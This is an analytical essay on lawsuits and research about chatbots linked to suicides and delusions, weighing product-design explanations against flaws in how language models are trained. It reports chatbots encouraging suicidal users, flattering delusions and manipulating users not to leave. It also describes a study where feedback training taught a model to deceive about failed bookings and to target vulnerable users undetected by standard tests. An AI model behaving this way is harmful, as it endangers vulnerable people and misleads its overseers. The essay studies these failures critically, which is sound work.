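The number of lawsuits has grown quickly. In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026) count at least ten against OpenAI and Character.AI by the end of 2025. These involved six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten died by suicide. By June 2026, OpenAI alone faced 18 similar suits from families in one California proceeding, according to Carrier's lawyers. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more against OpenAI in October.

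The suits against OpenAI blame "deliberate design choices", but this is not independent support for the design account. Product liability claims must show that a product is defective, and a lawyer has little need to ask whether the defect lies in the interface or the model's training.

### The case for doubt

Even if every quotation in these cases is accurate, one can still doubt that the chatbots caused the deaths. Someone has usually chosen the quotations. The messages in the Florida order are ones that Garcia's side highlighted. A reader who saw only Gemini's worst messages to Gavalas would not learn that it had also recommended crisis support. Lee's description of Sarai was accurate but left out the reply that helped to stop the attack. Selection also affects which deaths become known. A family has to find the conversations first, and lawyers are now advertising for clients, as Frances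 and colleagues point out.

Some users of any large app will die by suicide even if the app is harmless. Suppose a million people use a companion app and their suicide rate is 10 per 100,000 a year, close to the world average. About 100 of them would die by suicide in a year, and about 12 in any six weeks. The true rate among users could be higher, since lonely people seek these apps out, or lower, since many users are young. Either way, we should occasionally expect to see a death after six weeks of heavy use.

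The missing counterfactual is a harder problem. If R is the risk of suicide among users divided by the risk that the same people would have had without the app, and R is above 1, then the share of users' deaths in excess of what would otherwise have happened is

(R − 1) / R.

An app that raised the risk by 20% would turn 100 deaths into 120. One death in six would be an extra one, but nobody could tell which from the totals. The app would have to double the risk for extra deaths to make up half of the total. Evidence about a particular person can justify a higher or lower estimate than this average, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how much any of these apps changes the risk.

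Experiments on models do not show what would have happened otherwise, either. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* discusses Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 after allegedly reducing her medication with ChatGPT's encouragement. Two studies suggest that agreeable chatbots can be risky, but neither proves that sycophancy caused her death.

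Users were often ill before they started using the chatbot, too. Chail had reported hearing voices since childhood. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told Guo that a person's psychological profile strongly predicts whether conversations with an AI go badly. People who are getting worse may also turn to a chatbot more often, in which case heavy use is partly a symptom. Sewell Setzer was diagnosed months after he downloaded the app, but his difficulties may have started earlier, so the order of events is less clear in his case.

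Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died in April 2026. His parents say he had used ChatGPT for homework and hobbies for nearly three years before he began long conversations with it about philosophy. They also say that a police investigation found no history of mental illness, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). This is the family's account, and an illness can go unnoticed, but it would be wrong to assume that everyone in these cases was already ill.

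Case reports also leave out the people whom a chatbot helped. If the app in the example of a million users prevented 30 of the 100 deaths and caused 20 others, the total would fall to 90. Newspapers could report some of the 20 deaths the app caused and some of the 70 that would have happened anyway, but they would have no way to find the 30 people who survived because of it. Chail is an exception because the police asked him why he had stopped.

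Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* reports that studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that most people do not form emotional relationships with ChatGPT, but a subset do, and heavy use in this group is correlated with loneliness and dependence. The correlation does not show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use ChatGPT more. The findings also may not apply to companion apps, because many of their users come looking for a relationship.

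### Attachment to ELIZA

People became attached to chatbots long before anyone trained a language model. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program found the highest-ranked keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a template, changing "I" to "you" and "my" to "your". This could turn "I am unhappy at work" into "How long have you been unhappy at work?" If the program found no keyword, it used a stock phrase or went back to something the user had said earlier.

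Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. The tendency to read understanding and feeling into a computer's output is now called the ELIZA effect. According to Garcia, Google employees similarly warned that users might read too much meaning into LaMDA's text.

People became attached to ELIZA, which had no training data, reward model or romantic persona. Attachment to a chatbot is therefore poor evidence for either the design account or the alignment account, because it can arise without the causes either account proposes. A sceptic can add that much of the relationship comes from the user.

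The original ELIZA program mostly repeated people's own words back to them. It could not have made up a claim that a man's family was dead, as Chai's Eliza chatbot did. The ELIZA effect helps explain why people take such replies seriously, but it doesn't explain what the replies contain.

### The Belgian case again

These doubts also apply to the Belgian man's case. Readers have seen only excerpts from his conversations, and if Chai had millions of daily users, a few of them would probably have died by suicide in those six weeks regardless of the app. His widow and his psychiatrist knew him far better than any reader does, and they think he would have lived without the chatbot, but they have no way to check.

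His visit to the emergency department about a year earlier can support either side, since he was already unwell but not ill enough for the psychiatrist to admit him. Nobody knows how much worse he would have become by 2023 without the chatbot.

None of this excuses a recorded harmful reply. If a crisis-line volunteer encouraged a caller to die, the charity would remove the volunteer without waiting for proof that the caller had acted on it. What Erin told Nowatzki was just as bad, even though he was never at risk. A company that offers companionship to lonely people should also expect some users to be ill, so their illness is no defence.

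The design account and the alignment account are both attempts to explain why a chatbot produced a certain reply, so neither depends on proof that the reply caused a death. The sceptic's points about coincidence and earlier illness matter a great deal in court and in estimating how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent, but they matter less to the disagreement between the two accounts.

How the transcripts were selected matters more. Five terrible replies could come from fifty messages or from fifty thousand, so a few excerpts cannot show whether one product is worse than another.

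Carrier's case comes closest to a comparison, because her mother alleges that ChatGPT's behaviour changed after updates. If that is true, an earlier version gave the same person safer replies than a later one. But her condition may also have changed, her conversations had become deeper, and an update can alter both the model and the instructions around it. OpenAI could run her messages through each version, if it has kept them. Outsiders usually have to simulate conversations. The MIT researchers in *The chatbot delusion crisis* had no privileged access to data from OpenAI or any other technology company, so they had chatbots play users with conditions such as depression.

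## The view that product design causes the harm

Some lawyers, campaigners and researchers who study how people use technology think the chatbots would have done less harm if they had been designed differently, but they don't all mean the same thing by "design".

### Who blames the product

Megan Garcia's original lawsuit against Character.AI, *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), argues this view at length. Under the heading "Anthropomorphizing by Design", her lawyers argue that nothing forced the company to make its characters seem as human as possible, and they call doing so "simply a more lucrative design choice". In Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, Meetali Jain said more bluntly that "the deception is by design, and the platform itself is the predator."

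The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that advised Garcia's lawyers, says in its *Litigation Case Study* that incentives such as the race to dominate the chatbot market "drove Character.AI's dangerous design decisions". It also says that alternative designs lead to safer products.

Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, tested several companion apps with a Stanford mental-health laboratory. In its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), founder James Steyer says that companions "are designed to create emotional attachment and dependency". The group's separate review, *Character.AI*, calls the company a "third actor" in every conversation, because the company goes out of business if users don't come back. None of these groups is neutral, since two worked for Garcia's side and Common Sense Media was backing bills on companion apps in California and New York.

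Academic researchers have mostly extended the idea of dark patterns, interface tricks that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) defines "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" for the product's benefit. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a loop in which human-like cues make people rely on a chatbot emotionally, and this reliance makes the chatbot feel more present. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) is more cautious, linking causes to traits and traits to harms in a graph that it calls speculative and treating each link as a hypothesis for later research. It also warns that the features that help companions bond with users can be the harmful ones, so a company may be unable to remove the harm without losing the appeal.

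The judge in Garcia's case used similar language in May 2025, when she let most of the suit go ahead. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her as writing that the harmful interactions "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She had not ruled that the defects existed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that she treated the app as a product only where the defect lay in its design, not in the ideas or expressions within it. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have a strong reason to attribute as much as possible to design.

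### Features that could make a crisis worse

Replika users have supplied much of the evidence on how companion chatbots behave. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 people had posted on a Reddit forum between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers read 2,000 of them and found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 454 (22.7%). OpenAI's GPT-4o coded the rest, which brought the total to 10,371 (29.3% of all excerpts). The model may therefore have flagged harm more readily than the researchers did. A bigger problem is that people post the conversations that shock or move them, so neither percentage measures how often Replika behaved this way.

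A chatbot that claims to have feelings can make users worry about it. According to Garcia's lawyers, Character.AI's characters stuttered, wrote "uhm" and displayed the three dots that messaging apps show while a person is typing. When the lawyers' tester opened an account as a 13-year-old, a character called Mental Health Helper claimed to be a real person. The advocacy group ParentsTogether Action had adults use child accounts to talk to 50 Character.AI chatbots for 50 hours. The group logged 669 harmful replies and classed 173 of them as emotional manipulation, including claims to be human or to feel abandoned. It tested no other product for comparison.

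In a crisis, the user may start making decisions for the character's sake. Sewell Setzer wrote in his journal that when he and the Daenerys character were apart, they both "get really depressed and go crazy". A boy who believes this has a reason to return to the character, and a disclaimer in small print will not remove it.

Romantic and possessive characters compete with the user's family and friends, who are the people most likely to notice that something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues labelled 639 excerpts (6.2% of the harmful ones) as control. In one, the chatbot told a user to leave work early to spend more time with it. They labelled another 365 (3.5%) as manipulation, which included jealous replies when users talked about human relationships. Eliza's claim that Pierre loved it more than he loved his wife would fit the manipulation category.

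But the most common fault in this part of the taxonomy was disregard, with 1,358 excerpts (13.2%). One user wrote that someone had bullied their daughter, and the chatbot remarked that it was Monday. That looks more like a weak model failing to follow the conversation than a reply designed to keep a user talking. It could hurt someone in crisis as much as a jealous reply could.

Users who write chatbot characters know little about how other people use them. On Character.AI, the writer supplied a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting and a longer "definition", but could not read other people's conversations with the character. Someone could write a character as a joke and never learn that a suicidal teenager was talking to it.

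Garcia's lawyers also tested how well the app followed an author's instructions. They created one character instructed never to kiss anyone, another to refuse to tell stories and a third never to swear. The first kissed the tester after a few exchanges, the second told a story as soon as the tester asked, and the third produced a list of swear words. In a new chat, the third gave some again, though less readily. These were only a few trials by one side in a lawsuit, but they suggest that even a careful author could not reliably make a character safe.

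Memory turns a series of chats into something like a relationship. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls memory of the individual user "critical" for companions and "optional" for tools. Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate that companies had given chatbots a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Her lawyers allege that after Sewell mentioned suicide, the Daenerys character kept bringing it up, and they blame programming that pulls users back to a subject they want to leave. But a counsellor who remembered last week's suicidal remark would be better than one who forgot it, so whether memory harms or helps seems to depend on what the product uses it for.

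Some apps also do nothing when a user mentions suicide. A product can interrupt the role-play to show a message or bring in a person, but otherwise the chatbot replies in character. Zhang and colleagues put 304 excerpts (2.9% of the harmful ones) under self-harm and suicide. In one, a user announced a plan to die and the chatbot replied with the kind of cheerful encouragement people give before an exam. Zhang and colleagues call the chatbot an "enabler" in such cases, where the user raises the harmful idea and the chatbot endorses it or lets it pass.

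Character.AI could already interrupt conversations. While the lawyers' tester was posing as a 13-year-old, a notice that the chatbot had produced inappropriate content appeared eight times, although plenty of sexual content still got through. The company could presumably interrupt conversations about suicide in the same way, though veiled remarks are harder to detect than explicit ones.

### Appeals to stay

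The best evidence on any single feature comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which examines what happens when a user says goodbye. (The first author is Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, not Character.AI's co-founder Daniel De Freitas.) Across three collections of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so they often signal that one of an app's more absorbed users is about to leave.

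The researchers then audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o simulated a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps.

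De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with Flourish as evidence that a company's intentions shape how its app behaves. That is plausible, but the audit did not control for the underlying model, so training could also explain the contrast. Chai's result also fits poorly with a simple version of the design account. Chai has openly described selecting replies to keep users talking, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that showed any. Perhaps its reward models do not give clingy replies the highest scores.

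Two of the experiments suggest a possible reason. In the first, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion running on GPT-4 for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six scripted replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the second, 1,137 other people read a short exchange containing one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was a little plainer than in the first experiment.

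| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average further messages | Inclination to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
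| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The hint worked best, mainly by making people curious, and it did not make them more inclined to quit. The other replies drew extra messages partly by making people angry. Enjoyment did not explain any of these effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters the person repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measures retention would therefore have a reason to drop the crudest appeals and keep the hint.

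Another experiment compared people who had talked for 5 minutes with people who had talked for 15. The hint worked equally well on both groups, so its effect does not seem to depend on an established relationship.

The participants were not in crisis, and an extra minute of chatting does little harm. But a user in crisis who logs off at two in the morning might sleep or talk to his wife, and the worry is that the app keeps him from doing so. An app that responds to every goodbye by trying to keep the user chatting also treats every goodbye as ordinary, when one from a suicidal person can be a warning.

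These experiments held the model constant, but the researchers chose the crucial line themselves, so they could measure its effect on people but could not test whether a product's purpose makes a model write it.

### Whether training counts as design

The main objection to the design account is that it wrongly treats design and training as separate causes. Chai trained its chatbot for engagement using fine-tuning and a reward model, and its co-founder told Vice that the company did this optimisation itself. If the optimisation made the chatbot dangerous, the company implemented its design through training, so blaming either one does not rule out blaming the other.

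Garcia's lawyers also mix product design with the general behaviour of language models. They call Character.AI's product defectively designed partly because its model learned from toxic and sexual text. They attribute the list of swear words to a "design decision" to optimise the model to be helpful, and they describe language models as "inherently agreeable". But OpenAI also trained InstructGPT to be helpful. If this is a design defect, general assistants may well have it too, and the lawyers' argument begins to resemble the alignment account.

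Safeguards are just as hard to assign to either the product or the model. Vice noted in 2023 that ChatGPT and Google's Bard did not present themselves as emotional beings because their makers trained them not to. Garcia's lawyers propose safer designs of both kinds. Without changing the model, Character.AI could have added warnings and parental controls, admitted only adults and made the chat box look less like a messaging app. To stop its characters from saying "I" or telling stories about their lives, it would have had to change what the model writes. It could have tried written instructions first, but the lawyers' own tests suggest these would not have been enough.

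A defender of the design account can reply that the company's choice of goal causes the harm, and that training only carries out that choice. Two companies could apply the same reward-model method to the same base model, with one rewarding replies that keep users up late and the other rewarding replies that get users to call a friend. They would end up with very different chatbots, and the method would not explain the difference. Chai first used reward models to pick engaging replies and later, it told Australia's regulator, to hold back harmful ones. The Center for Humane Technology comes close to this reply when it traces bad design decisions to incentives, although it does not discuss training methods.

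This is a good answer for Chai, whose goal was engagement from the start. It is weaker where the goal was harmless. If a company trains a model to be helpful and the model learns to flatter, the choice of goal doesn't explain the flattery, and we have to look for the cause in training. The company may still be to blame if it noticed the flattery and did nothing. The answer also assumes that the chatbot ends up with the goal its makers chose, which is doubtful when a reward model measures that goal only roughly.

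Zhang and colleagues show how easily the two explanations can be mixed. They recommend better design, but they also saw "flaws in AI-human value alignment" when Replika agreed with users' bigoted or self-defeating remarks.

The defender's reply could support either of two claims. Let h(g, m) be the share of harmful replies that a chatbot gives when its maker pursues goal g with training method m. The strong claim is that training methods do not matter, so that for any goal and any two methods

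h(g, m₁) = h(g, m₂).

The moderate claim is that the goal matters more than the method. If so, switching from one realistic goal to another would usually change h more than switching methods would.

The strong claim is almost certainly false. If a model hardly ever generates a safe reply, selecting the best of four replies will fail, but retraining the model toward the same goal of safe replies might succeed. Garcia's lawyers could not make the strong claim without contradicting themselves, because they blame the training data.

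These points don't refute the moderate claim, which is the version worth testing. But it is vaguer than it looks, because the result depends on which goals and methods we compare. Replacing engagement with honesty is a large change of goal, but a change of method could easily matter more than a small change of goal, such as replacing one measure of engagement with another.

### What the account predicts

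A test of the design account has to separate the product from the model. If every change to a model counts as design, any difference between two chatbots is a design difference and the account can never be wrong. Here, the model means whatever comes out of training, and the product means everything around it, including the chatbot's purpose, personas, instructions, memory and safeguards. This definition of the product excludes goals that a company builds into training, as Chai did. To test the effect of those goals, researchers would have to train copies of one model with the same method but toward different goals.

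If product design causes the harm, the same model should behave differently in different products. It should respond worse to a simulated suicidal user when it plays a jealous partner and has no crisis procedure than when it serves as an assistant with one.

This view also predicts that different models will behave alike in the same product. If a company kept its "possessive girlfriend" character but switched to a better-trained model, the replies in a crisis should improve only a little. This prediction is the riskier of the two. The moderate claim allows for some difference between models, but it would be hard to defend if changing the model regularly affected the replies more than changing the product did.

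Companies have come close to running the second test. According to Garcia's lawyers, Character.AI stopped building its own models in 2024 and instead further trained open ones, such as Meta's Llama. If the design account is right, its characters should have behaved much as before. But the company also seems to have changed its content filters and raised its age rating around July of that year, so comparing the app before and after would not isolate the effect of the new models. Chai once served GPT-3.5 and its own models to different users of the same app, which is almost exactly the right experiment, but it published only how well each retained users.

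Common Sense Media's review of Character.AI suggests that a standard AI assistant "may be less risky" than a companion for teenagers who want someone to listen without judging. Researchers can test this by presenting both kinds of product with the same crisis scenario. But an assistant usually differs from a companion app in its model as well as its design, so either could explain a better result for the assistant unless both products ran on the same model.

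## The view that language models in general share the failure

Some of the worst conversations on record took place on ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers as a general assistant. People who hold the alignment account take this as evidence that the problem doesn't start with romantic personas or careless start-ups. Several of them discuss Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

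### Who blames the models

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Raine's death points to fundamental problems with controlling AI (Milmo, 2025, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*). Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue this at greater length in *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement concerns delusions more than suicide. They write that chatbots flattered people who were losing touch with reality, even though the same chatbots could explain, when asked in general terms, why such flattery is dangerous. No developer wanted this, and it continued while developers tried to stop it. They conclude that training does not reliably give a model the goal its developers intend, and instead produces "brittle proxies" of that goal.

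They compare the chatbot to a man called John, who agrees that flattering a friend on the edge of psychosis is wrong and then does it anyway. John behaves badly however ill his friends already were, so the argument does not depend on showing that chatbots made anyone ill. The comparison works less well for the inconsistency itself. John's inconsistency is surprising because we expect a person's stated views to guide what he does. There was never much reason to expect a model's answers to match, because it is continuing two very different texts when it answers a question about ethics and when it replies deep into a romance.

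Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) argue in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* that the risk comes from the architecture of language models and therefore exists in all of them. (The first author is the philosopher Bosco Garcia, not Megan Garcia.) They say a model gives the reply that would suit a typical person who wrote the same message. They imagine a patient with paranoid schizophrenia who writes that a cartel is after him. Advice to hide or call the police would suit most people who wrote that, but it feeds his delusion. They cite the Belgian case and Sewell Setzer's. In a later blog post, *LLMs and mental health* (2025), they call such tragedies "a systemic issue of currently-available LLMs". The Belgian case fits their account poorly, because a message telling a man that his wife and children are dead can harm him even if he reads it as a typical person would.

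Researchers at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, hold a more practical version of this view. After studying delusional conversations, they want lawmakers to treat alignment as a public-health issue, with standards for flagging sensitive conversations and more openness about how companies tune their models for safety.

These writers agree that the fault is general but disagree about its cause. Their three explanations concern different stages of training. One is that a base model continues whatever story it is in, so it answers despair with more despair. Another is that instruction tuning teaches a model to go along with the user. The third is that preference optimisation rewards agreement, because people like being agreed with or keep talking when they are.

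### Continuing a dark story

A base model could write very different replies to a man who tells a character called Mara that nobody would notice if he were gone. If the conversation so far reads like a novel about doomed lovers, Mara will probably reply that she would notice, and that she is the only one who ever will. If it reads like a transcript from a crisis line, she will probably ask whether he is safe tonight.

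Suppose, to keep things simple, that a model treats every conversation as either a romance or a counselling session. Then

P(reply) = P(romance) × P(reply | romance) + P(counselling) × P(reply | counselling),

where every term also depends on the conversation so far. Say the romance starts with a probability of 10%, and each new message is twice as likely in a romance as in a counselling session. The odds of a romance double with each message, so after five messages its probability has risen to 78%. Real models don't sort texts into two genres, but the example shows how a conversation can darken even if nobody trained the model to harm people.

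*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes base models in roughly this way. Their training text covers good and bad human behaviour, so they can play disagreeable characters as well as kind ones, and no character is the model's authentic voice. The story explanation therefore does not imply that base models tend toward harm. The same model could have played a good counsellor if the preceding text had suited one.

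In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), literary scholars at the University of Bergen, looked for such stories in published conversations. One was the journalist Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. At first the chatbot wrote in the businesslike tone of a search tool. After Roose asked several questions about its feelings and wishes, its style became emotional and almost childlike, and when he wrote that he trusted and liked it, it declared its love for him. It returned to its businesslike tone when he asked for help buying a rake.

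Roine and colleagues find the same pattern in ChatGPT's conversations with Raine and with Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died in July 2025. In both, its messages described a long struggle and treated death as the fitting end. They trace this to "a narrative arc latent in its training data". The passages they quote show the pattern, but they acknowledge that these come from the families' lawsuits, and they did not examine how the model worked. They also claim that chatbots introduce new plots to keep users coming back. A model that only continued stories would also produce plot twists, so the transcripts don't show that anyone optimised ChatGPT for engagement.

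The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, suggests how much a model's response to a delusion depends on the preceding text. A model may recognize a delusion in a new conversation and still support one after a long exchange. Over three weeks of conversations in 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He then described it to Gemini, which told him the discovery was not real. But according to Yudkowsky and Soares, when New York Times journalists tested whether Gemini would also support such a delusion, it did.

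There is experimental evidence too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models can drift away from their usual assistant persona when emotionally vulnerable users confide in them. As Lambert explains, the researchers compared a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) when it acted as an assistant with its activations when it played other characters. The average difference gave them a direction, v. If h stands for the activations at some point, the product

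p = ⟨h, v⟩

measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment. The researchers set a minimum, τ, and whenever p fell below it they added (τ − p)v to the activations, which brought p back up to τ.

In one example, a user told the open model Qwen 3 32B about a traumatic experience and then increasingly withdrew from other people. The model presented itself as the user's one reliable listener, approved of a plan to go off-grid and missed a possible allusion to suicide. With the correction switched on, it still offered comfort but suggested contact with other people. Because the correction did not retrain the model, the change in its replies suggests that persona drift caused the harmful ones. This is only one conversation, but Lambert reports that the method substantially reduced harmful drift more generally.

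The result extends the story explanation to instruction-tuned models. These models learn an assistant persona, but a long, intimate conversation can pull them away from it. The correction would have done little for Chai's model, which had learned to write in the style of a novel and probably had no assistant persona to return to.

### Going along with the user

The good answers that developers use in instruction tuning usually do what the user asks. For example, a woman might ask an assistant to write a message to her sister cancelling Sunday lunch and every lunch after that, and add that she doesn't want to discuss it. A friend would ask what was wrong, but an assistant that writes a polite message and offers a shorter version has done good work by the standard of its training examples.

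One exchange in the Raine family's lawsuit looks like this kind of compliance. ChatGPT first responded to a dangerous question with crisis resources, but dropped that safe response and answered the question after Raine said he was developing a character. Bosco Garcia and colleagues point out that the answer might have suited a novelist.

Researchers disagree about whether instruction tuning creates sycophancy. Perez and colleagues (2022) published one of the first measurements of it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that large base models already agreed with opinions the user had stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Wei and colleagues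 (2023) found sycophancy in Google's larger base models, and more of it after instruction tuning.

Yao and colleagues tried to settle the matter by testing 13 versions of open models from five families. They had base models, versions after instruction tuning, versions after preference optimisation and the final releases. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, once without help and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The researchers measured how far the model's own answer was ahead of the suggested one,

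gap = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer),

and called the amount by which the sentence reduced this gap the push. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

In older studies, a count of changed answers can hide how strongly a user's remark moved a model. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%. Its own answer leads by about 2.1 in natural log probability, so a push of 1.5 toward the suggestion doesn't change the answer. If another model starts with 45% and 35%, the lead is only about 0.25, and the same push changes the answer. The first model looks less sycophantic, but the user's remark moved both equally. Yao and colleagues found that training after the base stage multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty, so a count of changed answers could make the trained models look more independent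 than they were.

A claim in the prompt influenced every base model's answers, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable stranger's. Much of this may be simple suggestion, because a sentence that mentioned option B without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

The models differed more when the user objected after they had answered. Base models mostly kept their correct answers when the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The released models gave up more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. When the user named an alternative, the trained models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave in most often after instruction tuning, and less often after the preference optimisation that followed. In OLMo 2, they gave in more often after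 each training stage.

There is decent evidence that instruction tuning can make a model give in to users, as the compliance explanation requires. But the tests had at most two turns, mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and could include only three of the base models in the second turn. Giving up a quiz answer is also very different from agreeing with someone who wants to die. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations. The kinds were hard to tell apart in the text but easy to distinguish in the model's activations, so a result about one kind may not apply to another. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, add that current research does not test how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic replies.

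### Rewarding agreement

A man might tell a chatbot that his family never understood him. The chatbot could ask what happened and suggest that he ring his brother, or it could tell him that he sees things clearly and that his family never deserved him. If he gives the second reply a thumbs-up and the company trains the model on his rating, similar replies become more likely for him and for other people who write similar messages.

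Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, on four kinds of writing task. To look for a cause, they analysed existing data on human preferences and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one, and optimising replies for a reward model sometimes made them less truthful. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human judgements were probably part of the cause. That conclusion does not rule out contributions from the base model and instruction tuning.

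*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to the crisis cases. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained for safety, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, each simulated user told a chatbot therapist about a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and liked replies that supported the wish. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging these wishes. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

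Real users would not all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues then had only some users do so. Their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the descriptions did not say that the users were gullible.

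A small calculation shows why training can have this effect. Suppose harmful replies get a thumbs-up from 90% of vulnerable users and 10% of the others, and careful replies get one from 30% of vulnerable users and 80% of the others. With 2% of users vulnerable, the three policies score as follows:

- harmful replies for everyone: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6%
- careful replies for everyone: 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 79.0%
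- harmful replies for vulnerable users only: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 80.2%

In this invented example, a model that could not tell users apart would do best by being careful with everyone, but one that can tell them apart gets a slightly higher score by failing the few people who most need care. This happens even though the developer only asked for satisfied users. The example is the best reply to the claim that harm comes from a company's choice of goal, since no one in it chose to harm anybody.

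The usual safeguards worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in general safety data, up to three quarters of the training material, and the model still learned most of the harmful behaviour. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped more. But when the chatbot's task was booking tickets, filtering stopped it from lying about failed bookings, and it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same on them as the original.

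All the users were simulated, and in the therapy setting the model trained on single replies, not weeks-long conversations. Longer conversations made the training unstable. The researchers also chose the ratings that vulnerable users would give, so the experiment shows what happens if some people reward harmful advice, but not how many do. It is still important evidence for the approval explanation, because changing the training changed the model's behaviour.

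Williams and colleagues think paid raters are less open to this kind of exploitation than users are. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn what pleases raters on average but not which of them are lonely. A user's messages, however, reveal whether that user is lonely.

### OpenAI withdraws an update

OpenAI relied on paid raters for InstructGPT, but it later added users' ratings to ChatGPT's training. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's account, which Yudkowsky and Soares quote, the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week.

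According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and this and other changes weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is roughly what Sharma and colleagues would have predicted, and it happened in a product with hundreds of millions of users and no romantic persona.

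OpenAI had changed several things in training at once, so the effect of the extra signal is hard to separate from the others. Some of the sycophancy may also have come from ChatGPT's written instructions, which are part of the product. They had told it to match the user's "vibe" and tone until 28 April, when OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by telling it to avoid flattery. OpenAI's explanation is credible because it blames the company's own decision, but outsiders cannot check it by repeating the training without the extra signal.

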